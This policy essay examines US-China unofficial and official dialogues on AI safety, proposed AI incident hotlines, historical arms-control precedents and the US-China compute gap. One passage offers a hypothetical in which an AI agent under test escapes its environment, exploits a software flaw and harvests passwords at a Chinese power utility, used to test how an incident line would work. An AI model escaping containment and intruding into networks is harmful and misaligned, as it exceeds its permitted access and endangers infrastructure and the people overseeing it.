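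### Who speaks for whom

Little is known about who attends for the People's Liberation Army. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, spoke under his own name about the Thailand series, but DefenseScoop named none of the Chinese participants. Xu and Sun (2024) wrote in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most people in track two talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. "Military professional" could mean a serving officer, a retired one or a scholar at a defense university. Of these, only a serving officer is likely to know how the Chinese military tests its weapons today, and that officer would have the strongest reasons not to discuss it.

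Some Chinese participants do go beyond official language. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said he was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology is moving too fast for the government to keep up. Americans say this so often that it has become a cliché, but he considered it an important admission from the Chinese side. He did not say who made it or whether they were authorized to.

The deniability that lets participants speak freely also makes it hard for foreign participants to tell a personal view from an official signal. They have only rough clues. Identical wording from people with different employers suggests that somebody supplied it. A remark that other Chinese participants contradict is probably the speaker's own view. A change in the whole group's position between rounds is stronger evidence than either, especially if official documents later adopt it. Ryan Hass told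 the same podcast that progress has been "very jagged", with fruitless meetings and then sudden advances. Either new instructions from Beijing or a gradual growth in mutual understanding would produce that pattern.

Chinese participants also can't be sure that the Americans they meet have influence in Washington. Colin Kahl served under Biden and Hass under Obama, and neither can promise that anyone in the Trump administration will listen. A member of the Thailand group claimed that track two had real influence in the past. Without it, that person told DefenseScoop, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023, because officials on both sides first had to get comfortable with the subject. The claim is plausible, though the member has a stake in it. In 2025 the former officials and their ideas were still available, but the new administration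 had no interest in official talks on AI safety.

Edelman argues for track two because officials don't have time to spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write 50 pages on each question. He does not claim that it has better access than governments have. Someone in government must still want the result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither country has an institution that can evaluate models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy. An expert with a good proposal on testing military AI, for example, would have to take it to several offices. In Washington, the Treasury now leads the AI talks, and former defense officials have fewer old colleagues there.

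Some organizers have tried to hold unofficial meetings closer to official ones. Shortly before the May 2026 summit, Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, took part in quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing about the risk of losing control of AI. Kelly writes in *Ahead of Beijing* that he used them to test frameworks and look for common ground. The summit produced an AI dialogue, but no public evidence links it to these meetings.

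### Risks of taking part

Organizers can reduce the danger of leaks by choosing topics that people can discuss from published material, but they have less control over how others describe the purpose of the talks. In July 2026, former American officials argued that renewed official talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but Chinese security officers suspect the talks of serving this very purpose. Americans who defend unofficial talks in the same terms could make them more dangerous for their Chinese colleagues.

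Chinese participants bear most of the risk when a meeting is held abroad. An American who says too much may lose a security clearance or face awkward questions from an employer, while a Chinese participant could lose the right to travel for three years.

Publicity is a lesser but common danger. Chinese state media reported the track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026 on the day it took place, and Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) called the series "an important platform". Coverage like this can make a private exchange look like an endorsement of Beijing's account of the relationship, whatever the Americans said. The digital economy dialogue of October 2025 took a different approach. Its discussions were off the record, but the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, published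 a list of the delegates and an account of the results that both sides had approved.

### What organizers do about it

The most common remedy is to meet in a third country. Chinese participants then avoid the American border, and Americans avoid the risk of detention in China. This may be why the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the Thailand series have mostly avoided both problems. But it doesn't help Chinese researchers who cannot get permission to leave, and it doesn't always avoid American law. NeurIPS planned to hold its 2026 conference in Sydney, but its organizers still had to follow US sanctions because their foundation is American. Video meetings avoid the travel rules, as they did during the pandemic, but participants lose the private conversations they value most.

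Another remedy is to make the talks more technical. Xu and Sun argue that including scientists would help make the dialogue less political, because they can work on shared problems such as safety benchmarks and testing protocols. This advice has become harder to follow since 2024, because Beijing is now most reluctant to allow travel by the people Xu and Sun wanted to include, researchers and engineers from AI companies. Academics who do not work on the most advanced models can still go, but they know less about those models.

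The Thailand group used war games and draft testing standards to make its agenda technical without relying on company engineers. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the group was also working on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Neither military is publicly known to have adopted the code.

Small, stable groups have the best record of lasting. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued through a pandemic and two changes of American president, and the digital economy series reached its eighth round in 2025. Li attributes the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue's durability partly to its modest output, since a glossary is useful to both countries whatever the state of relations. Avoiding anything a government might object to helps a group last, but it also leaves the group with less to offer when officials are ready to negotiate about weapons.

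## The case for sustained dialogue

Broadly, supporters of sustained dialogue argue that AI exposes the United States and China to some dangers that neither can handle alone. They say these dangers are a small part of what the two governments argue about, and that it takes long conversations to identify them. In their view, experts can hold those conversations without committing anyone, and governments then take up the ideas they like. Supporters also argue that a line of communication has to exist before the crisis in which somebody needs it. They do not expect Washington and Beijing to become friends. On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman said the unofficial talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest", and compared them with American talks with the Soviet Union, which were hard and halting but sometimes useful.

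Advocates of dialogue propose a modest agenda. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Singer proposes starting with how to test models for the most extreme risks, including how to organize the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Neither country would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from a model, or any specialist biological knowledge. Singer rejects "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. Colin Kahl's equally limited proposals for the two militaries would leave both countries' weapons as they are.

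Ryan Hass observes that progress is jagged. The dialogue therefore has to be sustained, because nobody knows beforehand which meeting will matter. The same observation also makes the case for sustained dialogue hard to refute, since supporters can attribute any unproductive meeting to jagged progress. A fairer test is whether long dialogues have eventually changed what governments did.

### Interest without trust

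Enemies have shared safety ideas before. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, and American scientists discussed it with Soviet ones. The Soviet Union went on to develop its own controls. The American efforts may have made little difference, since Moscow already had good reasons to stop its officers from launching on their own authority, but they show that a government can share a safety idea with a rival it deeply distrusts.

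China asked for similar help in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining the locks would reveal too much about the design of American warheads. An unauthorized Chinese launch would have been as terrible as a Soviet one, so both countries still had an interest in preventing it, but this time helping meant explaining engineering details. Singer sets the limits on what to share in about the same place. Those limits also imply that the two countries will find it easiest to share the safety methods that matter least to their most advanced work.

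Disputes over other issues can interrupt talks even when both sides share an interest in them. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues. It also suspended talks on climate change, which endangers China regardless of what happens in Taiwan. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who supports AI talks, cites this example as a warning to those planning them in a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

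Many Americans worry that China will demand concessions for taking part in a dialogue, as it has done before. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that this tactic works only when one government wants the dialogue more than the other. If both feel about equally threatened, neither gains by holding out. They are right, but that condition is demanding, and the Geneva talks of 2024 did not meet it.

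### Have unofficial talks changed policy?

Advocates of track two usually cite the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 as meetings of elite scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries. A single businessman, Cyrus Eaton, paid for the first one. The conferences' greatest supposed success is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two missile-defense sites, later reduced to one.

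American scientists had concluded that missile defenses would make nuclear war more likely. If one country built them, the other could respond most cheaply by adding warheads until it could overwhelm them. In a crisis, each would also be tempted to strike first, because defenses would cope better with a damaged enemy's weakened retaliation than with a full attack. This reasoning was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military was still planning to preempt an American attack.

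In a 2022 case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, Rani examines each link in the supposed chain of influence, relying mostly on research by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University. The evidence that Americans persuaded Soviet scientists is good. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply skeptical of the case against missile defenses. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, and two American scientists who knew him before and after credited those meetings. Soviet scientists could have read the same case in American journals, but there it was argued in terms of American interests by people they had no reason to trust.

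The evidence that those scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders is much weaker. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, but almost no record survives of what they said. Soviet officials did later give the American argument as their own reason for limiting defenses. They may have believed it, or they may have repeated it to help the negotiations. They had also heard the same argument from American officials. Brezhnev wanted an arms-control success, and if his advisers had told him that missile defense would never work, he gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty. Rani considers it about equally likely that the leaders would have agreed anyway and that the scientists were important in swaying them.

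*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a much bolder claim from a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the missile-defense treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support for his group, as Evangelista acknowledges in his introduction to a set of reviews, *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), so the report is weak evidence of Pugwash's impact.

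Pugwash also worked differently from track two as Edelman describes it. He values track two as a place to explore new ideas, but Rani found no sign that the Pugwash conferences produced any on missile defense. The Americans arrived with an argument and spent years persuading people of it. Pugwash is also the most famous dialogue of its kind, so it shows how much such talks might achieve at their best but is weak evidence of what they usually achieve.

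Evangelista himself doubts that the lesson carries over to China. The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, and the Soviet economy was in relative decline, which gave Moscow a reason to save money on weapons. Soviet leaders respected scientists and listened to them, but it is unclear whether Chinese leaders do so on security matters. Meetings between Soviet and American scientists were rare enough to be special, whereas Chinese and American scientists have many other contacts. China took part in Pugwash, but according to the historian Gordon Barrett, whose work the reviews discuss, its government kept political control of the delegation and used it to pursue state interests. Western delegations were not entirely independent either, since some American members kept in close touch with the White House.

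The record with China itself is more mixed. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories began technical exchanges with their Chinese counterpart on subjects such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they jointly demonstrated the technology in Beijing. The following year a committee of the House of Representatives published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended even though they had been producing practical results. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security center in Beijing that did similar work. Some of the groundwork may date from the 1990s, but fear of nuclear terrorism after 2001 and President Obama's summits on the subject explain the center at least as well.

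A track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons lasted longer and is a harder case for the advocates. It began in 2004, and the Americans hoped it would lead to official talks, but it ended around 2019 without doing so. Both countries wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and the participants met regularly and learned a good deal about each other's thinking. Beijing still saw more risk than benefit in officially discussing its arsenal, which was much smaller than America's. The governments held one round of arms-control talks in November 2023, but by then China's arsenal had grown quickly and the dialogue had been over for about four years, so it is hard to give the dialogue much credit.

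The best recent example of influence comes from the fall of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Unofficial contacts passed this fear on to the Pentagon, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026) gives the unofficial channels part of the credit. They conveyed information that Beijing wanted Washington to have, and nobody had to change a policy or adopt an idea. That is less than Pugwash's admirers claim for Pugwash, but it is much easier to trace.

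Claims about what the AI dialogues achieved are harder to judge. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with laying the groundwork for Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The timing fits, and the participants did discuss nuclear use. But the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, so American officials did not need track two to give them the idea. The dialogue may have mattered on the Chinese side by making the wording familiar, though no Chinese official has publicly said whether it did. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says its authors had called for official AI talks shortly before Trump and Xi agreed to hold them in May 2026. Many other people had also called for talks, and the Treasury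 had its own reasons for wanting them.

### Thirteen opinions about what is feasible

In a survey at GovAI, a research organization, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for an official US-China dialogue on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on the topic, given all the ways such dialogues fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

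Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on how likely it was. The former officials thought cooperation was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. Kimmel notes that the software work might benefit from a statement of principles but would need close cooperation. The track two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

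When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, these topics came out ahead:

- the danger that current or near-future models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

The first three overlap heavily. Kimmel thinks they did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. The list omits the software proposal, one of the two that the officials considered most feasible.

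A sample this small cannot support a ranking. If one of seven people changes a score by two points, the average moves by almost 0.3, which could easily reorder topics with similar scores. The respondents came from Kimmel's professional connections and, for the track two group, also from referrals, so they may share many opinions. The track two group's optimism seems better supported because it appears on nearly every topic, but the same six people rated all twelve topics, so two unusually optimistic respondents would raise every average. People who organize unofficial talks also have a reason to think that talks work.

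The survey does show that some experienced negotiators think cooperation on AI safety would be valuable but expect most of it to fail. Their doubts are a useful corrective to more ambitious plans, including the proposal for a US-China pause in AI training by 2029 that Kimmel calls "wide-eyed". The survey's high score for nuclear risk also has some outside support. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a research project based on the same hunch, that agreement may be easier on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on either subject alone.

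Dialogue can be worthwhile even when the odds of success are low. A one-in-four chance of progress on biological weapons would justify many meetings, provided that the meetings had only minor drawbacks. Critics think the drawbacks are larger, because long negotiations can suit a government that wants nothing to change. Kimmel concedes this and adds that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing.

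### A line for AI incidents

The advocates' most concrete proposal is a line that the United States and China would use to warn each other about AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to one in September 2026, without saying how it would work. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes the two sides less likely to misread each other without limiting either side's weapons. Nobody can enforce the measure or check whether the two countries comply.

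Elmgren and Koh published a provisional design for the line after the May summit. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A model whose performance slowly gets worse would not count. The line would carry technical facts about dangers that both countries share, such as stolen models, terrorist misuse and loss of control. Other channels would handle disputes about blame and clearly hostile acts by either state. Taking part would be voluntary, and officials would use the line regularly between emergencies to check that it worked. The design has three tiers that govern when and how to use the line, drawing on an industry body's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

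The State Department could run the American side of the line with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has the technical knowledge that diplomats lack. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which operate around the clock. Al-Sayed notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) that people often suggest these centers as a model for AI.

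Elmgren and Koh want civilians in charge because China tends to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, instead proposes a dedicated military hotline. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity on a network, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). Such an incident would be hard to handle on a line that excludes hostile acts by states, because nobody would know at the time whether it was a hostile act.

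*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS report by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue meant to cover both needs. Its civilian and military subgroups would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. That agreement has lasted, but with interruptions. No talks were held between December 2021 and 2024, according to Clark, in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, so an AI channel with the same record would have been closed for more than two of the past five years. The two militaries met again in Honolulu in November 2025 (Heraldez 2025).

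Christopher LaRoche raises a more basic objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. As EconoTimes summarizes it, the two countries share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is true of the current channel, but Godek and Elmgren could reply that agreeing on criteria is the first task of the dialogue they propose.

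Agreed wording would not be enough, though. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, point out that a threshold works only if the people applying it can get the necessary data. A company will be the first to know about most AI incidents. Elmgren and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed system for companies to report incidents to their own government, but they would start building the channel anyway, because the channel and the reporting systems will both take years to build. An alert could also get lost inside a government. Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some part in governing advanced AI.

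### The unanswered call

The US and Chinese militaries already have a crisis line, the Defense Telephone Link, which they agreed to set up in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed into its airspace, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin used the line to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused the call. The Americans had thought the line was meant for this kind of event, but the Chinese defense ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

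Chinese officials have been hard to reach in other crises too. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's calls for several days after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Elmgren and Koh say that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered both times. During Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, neither Austin nor Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart.

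Freeman and McFarland think many Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", because American forces will take more risks near China if they know a phone call can smooth over any accident. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call would waste. Bureaucracy also delays a response. Junior officials have little authority to talk to foreigners and could come under suspicion for doing so, so nobody answers until the top leadership has settled on a position, which can take days.

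Past crises suggest that Beijing is more likely to answer a call when it wants reassurance than when it expects a complaint. It answered in 2020, when it feared an American attack and wanted to hear that none was coming, but not in 2023, when the balloon was Chinese and the caller was likely to complain. AI incidents will include both kinds of situation, so an AI line should work better for some of them than the balloon episode implies.

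A different kind of line might also help. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, argued in Lawfare in 2024 for an AI hotline, or at least an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. Freeman and McFarland support his suggestion of a text-only link on which an official can confirm receipt without replying. A duty officer could then acknowledge a message without having to speak for China. The first US-Soviet hotline also used text, to give each side time to read carefully before answering. One panelist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) made the related point that the slowness of human diplomacy can itself calm a nuclear crisis.

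### One incident, from detection to reply

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a winter Saturday in Washington, an AI agent being tested at an American company escapes its test environment. It finds a flaw in some common software and begins collecting passwords inside a power company in Guangdong, where it is 3 p.m. Such a scenario is easy to imagine after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

At 4 a.m. Washington time, the power company's engineers notice strange logins from an American cloud provider. They can't tell whether a criminal, a spy or a program is responsible. They alert the Cyberspace Administration, and because the target is the electricity grid, the security services soon hear about it too. The logins look to them like American preparation for sabotage.

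The American company notices at 7 a.m. and shuts the agent down, but doesn't work out where it went until 10 a.m., when it calls CAISI. Officials there have to decide whether this is an incident. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, an incident must endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. Nobody has lost power, so a cautious lawyer could say no, while an engineer who knows what those passwords open would say yes. LaRoche's objection applies here, when a warning would help most. A more specific threshold would settle the argument quickly. Jiang wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and the two governments could agree to report any unauthorized entry by an AI system into the other's networks in those sectors.

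At noon the State Department sends a text explaining that the intrusion came from a company's test, that no government agency ordered it and that the agent stopped at 7 a.m. The department lists the internet addresses the agent used and explains how to remove what the agent left behind. It does not explain how the agent escaped or what else it can do, since that would reveal how capable the model is. The addresses are the most valuable part because Chinese technicians can check them against their own logs. The denial alone would prove little, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

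It is 1 a.m. on Sunday in Beijing. On a voice line, the phone might ring unanswered. On a text line, the duty officer confirms receipt and passes the addresses to the Cyberspace Administration, whose technicians block them within the hour. A real reply has to wait for the leadership and may arrive on Tuesday. Until then, Washington knows only that someone has read the message. But the power company is safe, and the Chinese security services have an explanation they can test.

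If Chinese defensive software had struck back at the American cloud provider at 4 a.m., as Jiang fears, the line would have been too slow. By noon it could only have discouraged people on both sides from making things worse. The line would also be harder to rely on if the agent were Chinese and the power company were in Ohio. An official in Beijing would then have to tell Washington about a Chinese laboratory's failure on a weekend, before the leadership had decided what to say. Because use of the line is voluntary, the official could stay silent without breaking any commitment.

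## The case for pressure before agreement

Supporters of dialogue settle for voluntary steps because they doubt that Beijing will accept binding ones soon. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who blames Chinese unwillingness for the failure at Geneva, thinks Beijing might eventually accept them, but only after the United States has pulled much further ahead in AI. McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, made this case shortly before the May 2026 summit in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, titled *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026).

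### McGuire's argument

McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon, and he thinks the two governments will have to cooperate against such threats in the long run. But he believes Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind the United States than of dangerous models in the wrong hands. He put China about eight months behind, close enough for its leaders to think they can catch up. While they think so, they have little reason to accept limits that would keep China second.

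He also believes that Beijing uses safety talks to seek technology, and cites the Chinese complaints about chip controls at Geneva.

China also distrusts arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way. He adds that Chinese leaders have never experienced anything like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By his account, the two countries' nuclear talks had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis. About nine months after it, they had a hotline and a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

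He calls Biden and Xi's 2024 pledge on nuclear decisions sensible, but suspects that nuclear weapons are "a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

If all this is right, better conversation will not help, and Washington has to change Beijing's situation. McGuire sees three ways to do it:

- Loosen export controls, let China catch up, and hope it keeps its promises and doesn't use its new capabilities against the United States.
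- Tighten the controls until no loophole remains, so that the American lead grows. He calls this "maximum pressure".
- Leave policy alone and wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing as the Cuban crisis frightened Washington and Moscow.

He rejects the first because it gambles on Chinese goodwill, and the last because it gambles on a catastrophe. He estimates that maximum pressure could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then see American AI as a profound threat and would want to negotiate even modest limits on it. It would keep to the agreement for fear that superior American models would detect cheating and that Washington would retaliate. In the meantime, the two governments could talk, but only about safety and never about chips.

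McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects a longer lead to make cheating detectable. He does not explain how a better model would find a training run hidden in an ordinary data center.

### Others who want a bigger lead first

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds part of this view. He said in May 2026 that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". In a policy paper that month on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage. The company wants tighter export controls and an end to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, Anthropic expects that keeping the lead would allow constructive engagement with China on safety.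 Anthropic competes with Chinese companies for customers, so its advice also suits its business.

Some people want a US lead in AI but no agreement with China, and *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects limits on AI altogether. This view is a problem for McGuire as well as for supporters of dialogue. His plan ends with the United States accepting some limits after it has won a commanding lead, but that lead will strengthen the case of Americans who see no need for limits. In September 2026, Trump already gave the US lead as his reason for avoiding guardrails.

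### How far behind is China?

McGuire's eight-month figure matches an official measurement. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It estimated each model's ability from which questions the model got right and how hard they were, a method taken from educational testing. CAISI (2026) found V4 about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and kept some of them private.

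Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the distance between the top models had "closed almost completely". The gap looks larger in hacking, the capability that alarmed both governments in the spring. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, well below the newest American ones.

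*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the most recent figure, comparing models that anyone can download with the best public models from closed developers. On December 3 the leading downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American model had reached its score 93 days earlier. When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The 29-day increase reflects only the passage of time, so small changes in the gap are a poor basis for policy. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the true lead is probably longer.

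The gap in computing power is much larger. McGuire wrote that China would produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia this year, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. That comes to roughly 4 percent of Nvidia's output of computing power. McGuire's figure is probably lower because he counts other American firms too. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

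Satellite pictures also suggest a large gap in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power its computers could draw. They estimate that the site, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

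But China uses far more computing power than it makes. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much total AI computing power as China, and Dan Wang puts the ratio at seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. Chinese companies make up much of the shortfall with foreign chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that rented foreign computers will give China the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A Huawei chip is equivalent to between half and three-quarters of an H100, which dates from 2022. By those figures, renting abroad gives China about as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

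### Have export controls widened the gap?

Export controls have almost certainly held China back in hardware. They keep it from buying the lithography machines that print the densest circuits, and Somala and Bye doubt that China will have its own before 2030.

The evidence from models is weaker. The gap between American and Chinese models has moved up and down since Washington first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, whereas a steadily growing effect should have produced a growing American lead by now. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese companies are strong, were only four months behind the best closed ones. The controls may still have prevented China from catching up, since nobody knows how close it would have come without them.

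McGuire answers that the controls have never had a proper trial because Washington left so many ways around them, and he has a point. In November 2026 a House committee said that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. But an approved sale does not always lead to a delivery, and Bessent said that month that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

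Computing power may also start to matter more, because AI now does part of the research that produces the next AI. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, suggests that this may already be widening the American lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. Over a year, its lead would grow by nearly 11 months of work at the Chinese laboratory's pace. McGuire's figure of 18 months is therefore conceivable if nothing leaks.

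That condition is demanding. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights, copying research secrets or distilling American models. Export controls do nothing to stop a thief inside a laboratory's network. In the article, McGuire complains of Chinese theft but recommends no security measures for the laboratories.

### Does a weaker country sign?

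McGuire's plan could widen the gap and still fail if China refused to negotiate while far behind. When the Soviet Union was behind the United States in nuclear weapons, it rejected some agreements and accepted others. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963 the Soviet Union signed the test ban although it had far fewer warheads than the United States. It did not accept limits on its long-range missiles until 1972, by which time it had roughly caught up.

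The test ban may have been easier to sign because it let the weaker side keep building missiles. A ceiling on missiles in 1963 would have written Soviet inferiority into a treaty. If Beijing reasons the same way, pressure might produce agreements on notification or testing while making limits on capability less likely.

China's recent nuclear buildup is harder for McGuire to explain. The Pentagon estimated China's arsenal at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed negotiators, thinks China is racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating controls from a weaker position, and considers this the closest parallel to AI. McGuire can reply that AI is different because China can make warheads without American help but can't yet make the best chips. His prediction also applies only if China has given up hope of catching up, which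 it plainly hasn't done in nuclear weapons.

Pressure therefore works only if it changes what Chinese leaders believe, and so far they don't seem to despair. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chip controls were absent from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting relief while it pushed for self-sufficiency. This report weakens McGuire's claim that Beijing comes to safety talks for the chips, and so does Beijing's agreement in September to a dialogue and an incident line even though export controls were excluded. Neither required it to give up much, however, so McGuire could still be right about what it would demand for a harder commitment. His account of Geneva also seems more one-sided than the record. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported that the American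 delegation brought its own complaint, about Chinese misuse of AI.

A frightened China might also respond without signing an agreement. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubted its ability to control the most advanced models, it might put "good-enough" AI into military and factory equipment and try to stop the United States from turning better models into real advantages.

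### Must a crisis come first?

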